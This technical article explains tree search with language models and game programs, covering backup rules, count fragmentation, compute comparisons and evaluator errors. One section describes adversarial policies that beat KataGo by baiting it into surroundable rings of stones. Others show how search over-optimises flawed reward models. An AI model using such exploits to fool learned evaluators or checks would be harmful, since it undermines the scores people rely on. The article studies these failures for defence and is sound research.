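Voting compares responses only after the model has finished writing them, whereas tree search compares unfinished responses and puts more compute into the ones that look promising, as a Go program does with moves.

### Text in place of a board

In most of these systems, the root of the tree is the prompt, a move is the next step of reasoning, and a node is the prompt plus all the steps written so far. A step may be a sentence, a paragraph or a call to an outside tool such as a search engine. *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, a survey of such systems by Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), describes two alternatives. In one, the evaluator judges only the latest step instead of the whole text. In the other, each node is a complete solution and each move rewrites it.

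Systems also use different evaluators. A process reward model scores each step, while an outcome reward model scores only finished responses. Some systems use a compiler or a set of tests, and others prompt the language model to judge its own output. AlphaLLM uses a weighted sum of a value estimate, a process reward and an outcome reward.

Searching text differs from searching a game in three ways. A chess program can list every legal move, but the number of possible next sentences is practically unlimited, so a language-model program samples a few and can choose only among those. There is also no opponent, and adding a given step to a text always produces the same new text. Finally, text searches are smaller. Wei and colleagues give typical budgets of 16 to 128 simulations for mathematics, while AlphaZero ran 800 for each move in training.

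With so few simulations, averaging happens mostly near the root. If a program samples five candidates at each step and spreads 64 simulations evenly, each first step gets about 13 visits and each second step gets two or three. The third step has 125 nodes, so about half get no visits. The finished responses at the bottom of the tree usually have one score each, as in best-of-n.

### A language model that plays chess

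Board games let a language model use tree search without most of these complications. In *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*, Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.7-billion-parameter model on written records of positions in chess, Chess960, Connect Four and Hex. Given a position as text, the model lists the legal moves and estimates the chance of winning after each one. It learned the chess estimates from Stockfish. The model can also write out the position that follows a move, so the search doesn't need a separate chess program to apply the rules.

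Schultz and colleagues found that an AlphaZero-style search with roughly 100 to 1,000 simulations made their language model considerably stronger. They report that it played chess at grandmaster level while considering about as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster. They also trained the model to write out a search as text before choosing a move, which also improved its play.

The model gives each move a probability distribution over 64 ranges of winning chances. The program can turn this into one number by taking the most likely range or the mean of the distribution. Suppose one move has a 60% chance of a draw and a 40% chance of a win, while another has a 60% chance of a draw and a 40% chance of a loss. Taking the most likely result would score both moves as draws, but their means are 0.7 and 0.3 if a draw is worth 0.5. The mean still comes from a single evaluation, so it doesn't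 reduce noise as an average over many evaluations does.

This search also has a weaker safeguard against overrated moves than AlphaZero's does. Its prior policy comes from the same winning chances as its values, mixed with a small equal probability for every legal move. If the model overrates a move, the move's value and prior are both too high, so the prior can't steer the search away from it.

### Backup rules for different tasks

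Wei and colleagues summarise the usual configurations by type of task.

| Task | Backup | Typical evaluator | Example systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and logic | average or sum | process reward model | ReST-MCTS*, rStar-Math, LLaMA-Berry |
| Code | maximum | running the program on tests | PG-TD, RethinkMCTS |
| Answering from retrieved documents | minimum | process and outcome rewards | RAG-Star |
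| Agents that act in an environment | maximum of averages | success plus intermediate rewards | RAP, LATS |

The table shows common practice. This is weaker evidence than testing several rules on the same task, but the reasons for the differences are fairly clear.

A max backup is sound when the checker is exact. Suppose a model writes 20 programs from the same opening and one of them is correct. The mean value of the opening is 0.05, but the search can return the correct program, so the opening is worth 1. In a game, an opponent could steer away from the one good line, but there is no opponent here.

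If the checker only reports pass or fail, though, the max gives the search little guidance, because every node has a value of 0 until a program passes, and then the search can stop. The max becomes useful when programs get partial credit, such as for passing 6 out of 10 tests. Tests can also miss mistakes. If 2% of the programs are wrong but pass every test, a search that writes 64 programs has a 73% chance of producing at least one such program.

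With a learned score, backing up the maximum again leads to the winner's curse, and the search can make it worse. If all responses are equally good, an opening with 100 scored responses beneath it will usually have a higher maximum than one with ten, so the search visits it even more. An average doesn't drift upward as responses are added, which is a good reason to use it in mathematics when a reward model supplies the scores.

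Summing step scores instead creates a bias toward longer solutions. If every step scores 0.6, a five-step solution totals 3.0 and an eight-step solution totals 4.8.

The minimum suits answers that depend on a chain of facts. If three steps score 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, their mean is 0.67, but the minimum of 0.2 reflects that one wrong fact is enough to spoil the answer. Noise pushes the minimum down instead of up, and more so with more steps, so this rule favours short chains. Wei and colleagues give a typical depth of three to five steps for this kind of task and warn that the minimum is fragile when the scores are noisy.

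For agents, a program can average the rewards along each plan and then take the highest average. If one plan earns rewards of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2 and another earns 0.6 three times, their averages are 0.4 and 0.6, so the action that leads to both plans is worth 0.6. The single lucky reward of 0.9 has less influence than under an ordinary max. MCTSr, which rewrites complete solutions, also moderates the max by combining a node's own value with that of its best child.

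### How the final answer is chosen

A system can average scores during the search and still return the response with the top score. *VReST* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025), a system for answering questions about images, lets us compare this with other ways of choosing the final response. It used a 7-billion-parameter model to split each question into smaller ones and answer them in turn. After each step, the same model judges whether the smaller questions are useful and whether the latest answer is correct. The step's reward is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to "Yes", so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4 give a reward of 0.6.

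When a line of reasoning ends, the program sets each step's value to the average reward from that step onwards. If three steps have rewards of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4, their values become 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. The average is over the steps of one line of reasoning rather than over many simulations. In the published formula, visit counts affect only the exploration bonus.

Zhang, Peng and colleagues tested three rules for choosing the final answer. The greedy rule starts at the root and follows the highest-valued step each time. The best-trace rule returns the complete line of reasoning with the highest average reward. The voting rule takes the ten lines with the highest rewards and returns their most common answer. None uses visit counts, which would mean little after the program's ten iterations. The table shows percentage accuracy on two visual mathematics tests and one test of reading scientific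 charts.

| Method | MathVista | MathVision | CharXiv |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ordinary response | 54.60 | 14.47 | 27.30 |
| Best-of-n | 57.70 | 19.08 | 31.80 |
| Majority vote | 62.30 | 21.71 | 30.90 |
| VReST, greedy | 60.00 | 23.03 | 31.30 |
| VReST, best trace | 64.50 | 26.64 | 33.10 |
| VReST, vote | 65.40 | 28.29 | 38.10 |

Voting did best on all three tests. It beat the best trace by five of 304 questions on MathVision, which could easily be chance, and by 5 points on CharXiv. Picking the finished trace with the top score exposes the result to the winner's curse again. Averaging the scores along each trace probably removes only part of the noise, because the same model judges every step and each judgment covers much of the same text as the one before. The greedy rule did worst, perhaps because it picks the highest noisy value at every step.

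Some systems, such as Socratic-MCTS, also use votes during the search. Wei and colleagues report that rStar, which preceded rStar-Math, sets rewards for finished responses by majority vote, so it too can reinforce the model's common mistakes.

### Rewordings with separate counters

In chess, a move from a given position has one visit count. A language model can express the same idea in many ways, and an ordinary search tree gives each wording its own node, value and visit count. *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) calls this count fragmentation.

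In one of their search trees, branch A solved an algebra problem by substitution and had eight visits. Branch B used the same substitution in different words, and branch C used another method. B and C had one visit each. With ten visits in total and an exploration constant of 1, their version of UCT gives A a bonus of 0.55 and B and C 1.55 each. If A and B shared a count of nine, B's bonus would fall to 0.52, and C would be the only branch with the high bonus for a barely explored method.

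Continuations sampled from the same starting point are often near-duplicates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Budget Allocation for Efficient LLM Tree Search*, Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had an 8-billion-parameter Llama model continue partial solutions to school mathematics problems, then used a neural network to measure how similar the continuations were in meaning. Most pairs from the same starting point scored above 0.95, where 1 means identical. Texts about one simple problem always look somewhat alike, but the more similar continuations also led to fewer distinct answers.

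Zhang, Zhou and colleagues calculated what separate counters cost. They assumed that each inferior strategy c has m_c equivalent wordings and an average reward Δ_c below that of the best strategy, which has only one wording. They then measured cumulative regret, the total reward that a program loses over T evaluations by not always choosing the best option. For large T, it is approximately

- 2 ln T · Σ m_c / Δ_c with a separate count for each wording;
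- 2 ln T · Σ 1 / Δ_c with one count for each strategy.

If every inferior strategy has m wordings, keeping a separate counter for each wording makes the regret m times as large. The same factor appears in their result for a whole tree.

The result applies to very long searches. With separate counts, its formula gives about 2 ln T / Δ² evaluations for each inferior wording. For a gap Δ of 0.2 and T = 128 simulations, that is about 243 evaluations per wording, more than the whole search contains. The proof therefore shows that fragmentation can be wasteful, but not how much a search of 128 simulations would gain from shared counts.

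Cumulative regret measures performance during the search, but counting each wording of a strategy separately can also affect the final choice if the program plays the most visited move. Suppose the best strategy has five wordings with 12 visits each, and another strategy has one wording with 30 visits. The program picks the other strategy, although the best one has 60 visits in total. This is the same problem as a vote split among several correct answers. The mean values are also less reliable, because each of the five averages contains 12 evaluations instead of 60.

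### Learned counts

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues propose LPC-MCTS, which replaces visit counts in the exploration bonus with estimates of how familiar a piece of reasoning is. A small added network makes these estimates from the language model's internal representation of the text. Each time a representation appears in training, the program pairs it with 20 new coin flips, recorded as +1 or −1, and trains the network to predict them. Because the flips are random, the network's best prediction for each of the 20 is its average across the representation's appearances. If a representation has appeared n times, the expected square of each average is 1/n.

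The program can therefore estimate a count by squaring the network's predictions, averaging the squares and taking the reciprocal. An average square of 0.25 corresponds to a count of about four. Texts with similar representations get similar predictions, so visits to one wording can raise the count of another. For each node, the program takes the least familiar 30% of the tokens the model wrote, leaves out isolated ones, and averages over those that remain.

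Branches with the same reasoning share visit counts, but only weakly. After 16 training updates on one branch, the estimated count of a sibling with the same reasoning rose by 5.5% on average, while that of a sibling with different reasoning fell by 3.2%. An exact shared counter would have added all 16 visits to the first sibling and none to the second.

In the main test, language models that could run code attempted problems from five mathematics competitions. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues trained each model with LPC-MCTS and then searched with either ordinary or learned counts. The table gives the average percentage of correct responses, with 16 responses per problem.

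| Model | No search | Ordinary counts | Learned counts | Gain from learned counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.25 | 29.00 | 32.79 | 3.79 |
| Qwen3-4B | 54.00 | 63.79 | 66.50 | 2.71 |

With 150 problems, the gains are equivalent to solving about six and four more every time. Learned counts also reduced generated text by 42% for Qwen2.5-7B and 22% for Qwen3-4B in tests on 60 of the problems. On questions that required searching Wikipedia, two other models gained only 0.58 and 0.45 points in accuracy. The trees for those questions had fewer distinct branches, so there was less to share.

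These gains at test time show the value of a fixed preference for unfamiliar reasoning, but they don't directly confirm the theory of shared counts, because the small network stops learning before the test. Its estimates then reflect what the model encountered in training, so a branch that looks unfamiliar keeps its bonus however often the program visits it. The bonus changes only when the program adds new siblings.

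LPC-MCTS changes which branches the program explores, but it still averages values over actual visits. The test doesn't include choosing a final answer, because the score is the share of correct responses among all 16. This scoring also makes the gain from search over no search hard to interpret. The program gave each finished response +1 if its answer matched the current majority and −1 otherwise, so the search favoured the most common answer. If the right answer is already the most common and makes up 40% of the responses, a search might raise its share to 60%. The average score would rise by 20 points, but a majority vote would return the right answer either way.

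### Tree search at equal compute

Wei and colleagues report that tree search often improves results by 10 to 40% over a single response written by always taking the most likely next token, when a program can check the answers reliably. For open-ended writing, they find only marginal gains over strong alternatives. But a single response is a weak opponent for a method that writes dozens, so the more useful comparison is with best-of-n or voting at the same compute. They suggest estimating the compute for each question as

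2 · P_m · T_m + 2 · P_e · T_e + V,

where P_m and P_e are the numbers of parameters in the language model and the evaluator, T_m and T_e are the numbers of tokens each one processes, and V is the cost of any other checks, such as running tests.

Suppose a program writes 16 responses of 1,000 tokens each, and the evaluator is as large as the language model. In best-of-n sampling, each model processes 16,000 tokens, for a total of 32,000. If a tree search also produces 16 responses but scores each one after every 100 tokens, rereading the text from the beginning, the evaluator processes 88,000 tokens. The total rises to 104,000, or 3.25 times as many, although storing earlier computations can avoid much of the rereading.

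*VReST* doesn't compare the methods at equal compute. Its graphs compare ten search iterations with ten sampled responses, but the program writes five candidates for every step. An iteration that starts at the root therefore produces about five times as much reasoning as one response, and the model also judges every candidate. Later iterations can start further down the tree and write less. The lead over majority voting might remain at equal compute, but the published results don't show whether it would.

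The searches with ordinary counts in *MCTS Is Counting the Wrong Thing* used even more text. Qwen3-4B generated about 81 million tokens for 60 problems with 16 responses each, or 84,000 per response. If the training limit of 18,000 tokens per response also applied in the tests, direct sampling could have produced at least 74 responses per problem from the same number of tokens, enough for a much larger vote. Search also didn't always raise the average score. Before reinforcement learning, it lowered Qwen3-4B's score from 30.46% to 27.38%.

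Huang, Lyu and colleagues counted the tokens used by MCTS and by beam search, which keeps the highest-scoring partial responses at each step and has no backup. Their method, UAA, can be added to either. It measures how much the candidates for the next step differ. When they are nearly the same, it keeps only the best few and generates fewer continuations of each. The table shows accuracy and the number of generated tokens, in thousands, with a process reward model as the evaluator.

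| Model and test | Beam search | MCTS | MCTS with UAA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K | 91.33%, 2.8 | 92.00%, 8.9 | 91.33%, 6.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MATH-500 | 59.33%, 8.1 | 63.00%, 17.6 | 65.00%, 10.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, AIME 2024 | 8.89%, 20.8 | 8.89%, 33.5 | 8.89%, 16.4 |
| Qwen3-32B, GSM8K | 97.50%, 4.0 | 98.00%, 16.9 | 99.00%, 9.5 |
| Qwen3-32B, MATH-500 | 86.33%, 10.1 | 84.00%, 27.8 | 84.00%, 18.1 |
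| Qwen3-32B, AIME 2024 | 33.33%, 35.7 | 16.00%, 66.2 | 20.00%, 45.8 |

MCTS used between 1.6 and 4.3 times as many tokens as beam search. It was clearly more accurate only for the Llama model on MATH-500, and with UAA it kept that advantage while using about a third more tokens than beam search. For the stronger Qwen model, MCTS was less accurate on both harder tests, though AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. When the model's own confidence replaced the reward model, MCTS reached 88.00% on MATH-500 with 134,000 tokens per question, while beam search reached 86.67% with 10,000. UAA reduced MCTS's use to 14,000 tokens without lowering accuracy, which suggests that most of the original search was redundant.

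The best method may depend on the question. Nguyen and colleagues cite work by Damani and colleagues indicating that tree search is better than parallel sampling at finding correct solutions to more complex problems. They also cite Snell and colleagues, who adjusted compute to the difficulty of each question and used a quarter of the compute of best-of-n, although estimating the difficulty also took considerable compute. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small network to choose a method for each question before the language model starts writing. On a set of mathematics problems, choosing methods this way used up to 75% fewer tokens than applying one method to every question, at the same accuracy.

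Search has also been less useful for training language models than it was for AlphaZero, which improved by learning from its own searches. According to Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, DeepSeek's report on its reasoning model R1 describes the difficulty of improving a model repeatedly in this way. That difficulty concerns training, so searching with a finished model may still help. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also found only small gains from training with ordinary MCTS when the models answered without search. Average accuracy was 22.33% for Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 21.63% after training with a standard reinforcement-learning method, and 53.29% for Qwen3-4B, compared with 51.96%.

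## Errors that averaging and counting do not remove

When an evaluator consistently overrates an option, averaging its scores can make the wrong choice more certain.

Suppose option X is worth 0.4, but every evaluation of it is biased upward by 0.3. Option Y is worth 0.6, and its evaluations are unbiased. Each evaluation also contains independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.2. X's scores average 0.7 and Y's average 0.6. The table shows what happens when a program evaluates both options equally often and picks the one with the higher mean.

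| Evaluations of each option | Chance of choosing X | Average true quality of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64% | 0.47 |
| 16 | 92% | 0.42 |
| 100 | over 99.9% | 0.40 |

Choosing between X and Y by coin toss would give a higher average quality, 0.50. If the evaluator overrated X by 0.1, X's scores would average 0.5, and the percentages in the table would apply to Y instead. Averaging therefore helps only if the bias in X's favour is smaller than the real difference in quality, which is 0.2 here.

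X's inflated mean also inflates its visit count. Under UCT with c = 0.5, and ignoring noise, X would receive about 77% of the first 100 visits, 92% of the first 1,000 and 98% of the first 10,000. This high count means that X's mean is steady, but does not show that the mean is correct. A lower confidence bound does not reveal the error either. After 1,000 visits, with z = 3, the bound is 0.68 for X and 0.53 for Y, although X is worth only 0.4.

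### Attacks on KataGo

Researchers can look for errors of this kind in Go by training a second program to exploit them. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained an attacker against a fixed copy of KataGo in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022). The attacker could query KataGo's network during its own search. Its training took about 14% as much compute as KataGo's.

A Go player captures a group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The attacker places a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside and captures it, which usually decides the game. The attacker is otherwise weak and loses to human amateurs.

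| KataGo's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| no search | 100% | 1,000 |
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players at 4,096 visits. At 10 million visits, a move takes more than an hour on high-end consumer hardware. A Go expert among the researchers learned the method from the attacker's games and, without a computer's help, used it to beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

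In the games it lost, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. Most positions in its search tree therefore had the same error, and averaging them did not remove it. A larger search can still help by reaching positions close enough to the capture for the network to evaluate them correctly. In ten positions where KataGo had made the losing move with 1,600 visits, it ranked a winning move first in two cases with 5,000 visits and in eight with 500,000.

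Those positions came from an early version of the attacker, trained only against searches of up to 256 visits. The final version trained against searches of up to 131,072 visits. When it beat KataGo at 10 million visits, the capture came an average of 8.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to win, compared with 6.4 for the early version. The attacker had apparently learned to set traps that take more moves to complete. Wang and colleagues also took five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits per move. Given 1 billion visits on each, KataGo chose a losing move in all five.

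KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions with these rings. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against the new network, which used only 32 visits per move. But after further training, the attacker began to win again.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, attacked later KataGo networks and tried two defences of their own. In one, they spent nine rounds alternating between training the attacker and training KataGo. In the other, they trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, which was one suggested cause of its vulnerability. The table combines these results with those of Wang and colleagues.

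| Network under attack | Attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits | Attacker's win rate with more search |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 97% | 72% at 10 million |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 47% | 17.5% at 100,000 |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65% | 27% at 65,536 |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 75% | 56% at 65,536 |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 59% | 42% at 65,536 |
| Vision transformer | – | 78% at 65,536 |

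The rows show that every defence failed against a new attacker, and that all these attackers still relied on rings of stones. After each round of training in the nine-round defence, KataGo beat the previous attacker in more than 95% of games at 256 visits. The next attacker then used a slightly different ring, which a human would find no harder to deal with. Because the rows involve different attackers, they don't show that KataGo became weaker between 2023 and 2024.

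Search gave much better protection against some other attacks. One attacker won 81% of its games against the nine-round network at 512 visits but 4% at 4,096. How much search helps probably depends on how soon the consequences of a mistake appear. More simulations correct a consistent error if they reach positions that the network evaluates properly, but an attacker can learn to play so that the search does not reach them.

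### Search guided by learned scores

Reward models for text also make consistent mistakes. Yu and colleagues describe a GSM8K question on which a reward model ranked a long, wrong solution first among 1,000 responses. The solution halved the wrong quantity, reached 50 instead of 100 and ignored the required answer format. On another question, the same model ranked a short, correct solution 976th. Yu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate a preference for long explanations, so the examples don't show how common such mistakes are.

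In best-of-n, errors like these affect only the final choice. A tree search uses scores at every step to decide which partial solutions to continue, so it can discard the right approach long before the answer is complete. Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, measured this with a beam search that generated eight continuations of every partial solution it kept. They compared it with sampling the same number of complete solutions independently.

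They measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one complete solution is right. Their two evaluators were a process reward model and an outcome value model, which estimates the chance that a partial solution will lead to the right answer. The table shows the coverage of search minus that of plain sampling, in percentage points, for a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeekMath model on problems from the MATH test.

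| Evaluator | Complete solutions | Level 1 (easiest) | Level 3 | Level 5 (hardest) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome value model | 1 | +11.6 | +21.3 | +7.0 |
| Outcome value model | 32 | −3.1 | −15.6 | −23.9 |
| Process reward model | 1 | +8.5 | +12.1 | +2.5 |
| Process reward model | 32 | −11.6 | −42.5 | −37.8 |

Search was better than plain sampling with one complete solution and worse with 32. It generated roughly eight times as much text for each complete solution, so plain sampling would compare even better at equal compute. The losses were largest on the harder problems, where search should be most useful. When Yu, Li and Wang left Level 5 problems out of the training data, the value model's deficit on those problems at 32 solutions grew from 23.9 to 32.8 points.

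In 77 to 89% of the examined failed searches that used the value model, the program had at some step discarded every partial solution that could still lead to the right answer. Larger candidate pools contained such a partial solution more often, but the evaluator became little better at keeping one, and sometimes became worse.

Coverage doesn't measure whether a program can pick the right answer from its 32 solutions, so these results overstate the advantage of plain sampling for a user who needs one answer. *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (2025) compares tree search with best-of-n, which picks one answer. With a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and its process reward model, tree search did no better than best-of-n despite using more compute. According to the paper, this was because the scores for partial solutions were unreliable and became worse as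 the reasoning got longer. Best-of-n avoids some of these errors because it only scores complete solutions.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (Joo and Klabjan, 2026) gives a theoretical reason for the decline. It shows that partial solutions with no route to the right answer become more likely to receive misleadingly high scores as the reasoning gets deeper. Repeated selection adds to the risk. If an evaluator gives 5% of dead ends a very high score and the program examines eight dead ends at each step, the chance of at least one such score is 34% at a single step and 87% over five steps, assuming independent errors.

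Their remedy, maximin search, chooses partial solutions that still look good in the worst case across a range of plausible errors in the scores. It needs no further training. They report average improvements of 17 to 35% over ordinary search with the same kind of evaluator, and better results than the alternatives in 14 of 16 settings.

More samples can keep helping if the evaluator has better evidence. *FineVerify* (2026) tests a method that takes questions requiring a search through documents, divides each into smaller questions, and checks the candidate answers against evidence for each part. On BrowseComp-Plus, its accuracy rose from 49.5% with one sample to 70.0% with 16, while majority voting hardly improved because many wrong answers were plausible. The test ended at 16 samples, so accuracy could still decline with more.

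The mathematical results come from small models, and Yu, Li and Wang suggest that larger evaluators trained on more data might reduce the problem. These results are weak evidence about how current systems would perform, but they show that search can lose its advantage as the budget grows.

### What limits shared error in games

The rules of the game, the opponent's moves and the program's own training give a game program some protection against shared error. Language-model systems have only partial counterparts to these.

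When a line of play reaches the end of the game, the rules give an exact result and the program no longer needs the network's estimate. In the example with X and Y, suppose a fifth of the evaluations beneath X were exact results averaging 0.4. X's mean would fall from 0.70 to 0.64, which is still above Y's 0.60. Exact results would have to make up more than a third of the evaluations for Y to have the higher mean, and a search from the middle of a Go game seldom reaches the end that often.

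Tests provide a similar check for code, and proof checkers provide one for formal mathematics. Yu, Li and Wang point out that with an exact checker, coverage equals accuracy, because the program can identify any correct solution it has written. But tests can miss mistakes. A proof checker confirms that a proof establishes a formal statement, but someone must first translate the original problem into that statement. If the translation is wrong, every proof that passes has the same error. Essays and advice usually have no exact check. A finished text is easier to judge than a partial one, but the reward model's score is still an estimate.

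The opponent's moves within the tree provide the second protection. If the network overrates a position for White, the search may find a reply by Black that refutes the evaluation. Taking turns also limits the winner's curse, because White's choices favour positions scored too high for White and Black's favour positions scored too low. This protection is incomplete because the same network suggests and evaluates moves for both sides. If it misjudges a ring of stones, it may also overlook Black's threat to capture the ring.

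In text generation, every selection favours high scores, and no opponent selects low ones. Sampling more responses for best-of-n is therefore somewhat like training an attacker against KataGo, although random sampling finds errors much less efficiently. The checks in *FineVerify* partly substitute for an opponent because they can reject an answer that fails one part of the question. A developer could also prompt a second model to argue against each response, but a model with the same preferences may miss the same mistakes.

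Game programs also train on positions that their own searches reach. KataGo's value network learns to predict who wins the games that KataGo plays against itself. If the network overrates a position and the search steers towards it, the program will tend to lose from there, and training on those losses will lower the estimate. This correction works only for positions that occur in the training games, and rings of stones are normally very rare. Since the vision transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues consider the self-play process a likely cause.

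A developer could likewise run best-of-n, collect new judgments of the responses it selects and retrain the reward model on them. A program can easily make these judgments for mathematics problems with known answers. For most other tasks, people would have to make them, and a judge who also prefers long answers would confirm the reward model's mistake. The developer would also have to repeat the process after changing the language model or greatly increasing n, because best-of-n would then select different responses.

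The Go experiments suggest that such retraining would mainly correct the errors it covers. In the nine-round defence, finding new attacks took 18 times as much compute as training KataGo to resist them. The imbalance might be similar for text, where the number of possible responses is far larger, but the Go experiments didn't measure this.

### Penalties on unusual responses

The softer selection rules described earlier limit the effect of a wrong ranking without correcting it. Khalaf and colleagues call this hedging. In the example with X and Y, soft best-of-n with a temperature of 0.1 would choose X about 73% of the time after many evaluations, instead of almost always. Yu, Li and Wang used the same formula to draw partial solutions within beam search, and the search kept at least one viable partial solution up to 12 percentage points more often. They measured this only at individual steps,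 so the effect on complete searches is unknown.

Another approach is to lower the scores of unusual responses. The penalty in *From Curiosity to Caution*, mentioned earlier, changes each score to

r̂(x, y) − λ · ‖P(x, y) − T(x, y)‖²,

where T(x, y) is the reward model's internal representation of a response, P(x, y) is a small network's prediction of that representation, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Yu, Wu and Block trained the small network on the base model's responses to GSM8K training questions, which doesn't require anyone to mark the responses as right or wrong.

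The penalty could correct the choice between X and Y if X were unusual. X's average score is only 0.1 higher than Y's, so Y would win if X's penalty were more than 0.1 larger than Y's.

To see whether the reward model's representations matter, the researchers compared them with those of a random, untrained network. The table shows accuracy on GSM8K with 512 responses per question. The weight ranges from 0, where only the reward model's score counts, to 1, where only the penalty counts.

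| Weight on the penalty | Reward model's representations | Random network's representations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 71.2% | 71.2% |
| 0.4 | 76.0% | 72.1% |
| 0.8 | 81.0% | 74.9% |
| 1 | 79.8% | 72.9% |

The penalty worked much better with the reward model's representations. Larger versions of the prediction network had about half the prediction error of the small ones but gave slightly lower final accuracy. The researchers suggest that the larger versions also predicted unusual responses well, which made those responses harder to detect.

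They also proved, in a simplified linear model, that the method's advantage over ordinary best-of-n grows at least in proportion to √(ln n). The proof requires strong assumptions about the reward model and the prediction network. In the experiments, accuracy with the penalty still fell between the best n and n = 512, by 1.5 points on GSM8K and 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard.

Part of the benefit may come from recognising the expected answer format. The penalty moved the long, wrong solution from first place to 996th, which the researchers attribute to the solution lacking that format. Recognising the format is useful on a test that requires one, but less relevant to essays. Their main tests also used only one small language model and one reward model, so the best weight could differ in other setups.

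InferenceTimePessimism, the method of Huang and colleagues described earlier, limits how far selection can move from the base model. Yu and colleagues consider it too conservative because it also makes unusual but better responses less likely to be selected.

A penalty on unusual responses can make the same mistake, since an excellent answer may be unlike anything in the prediction network's training data. It also does little about errors common in ordinary responses. If the base model often repeats a false claim and the reward model scores it highly, the claim will resemble the network's training data, and the penalty will be small.
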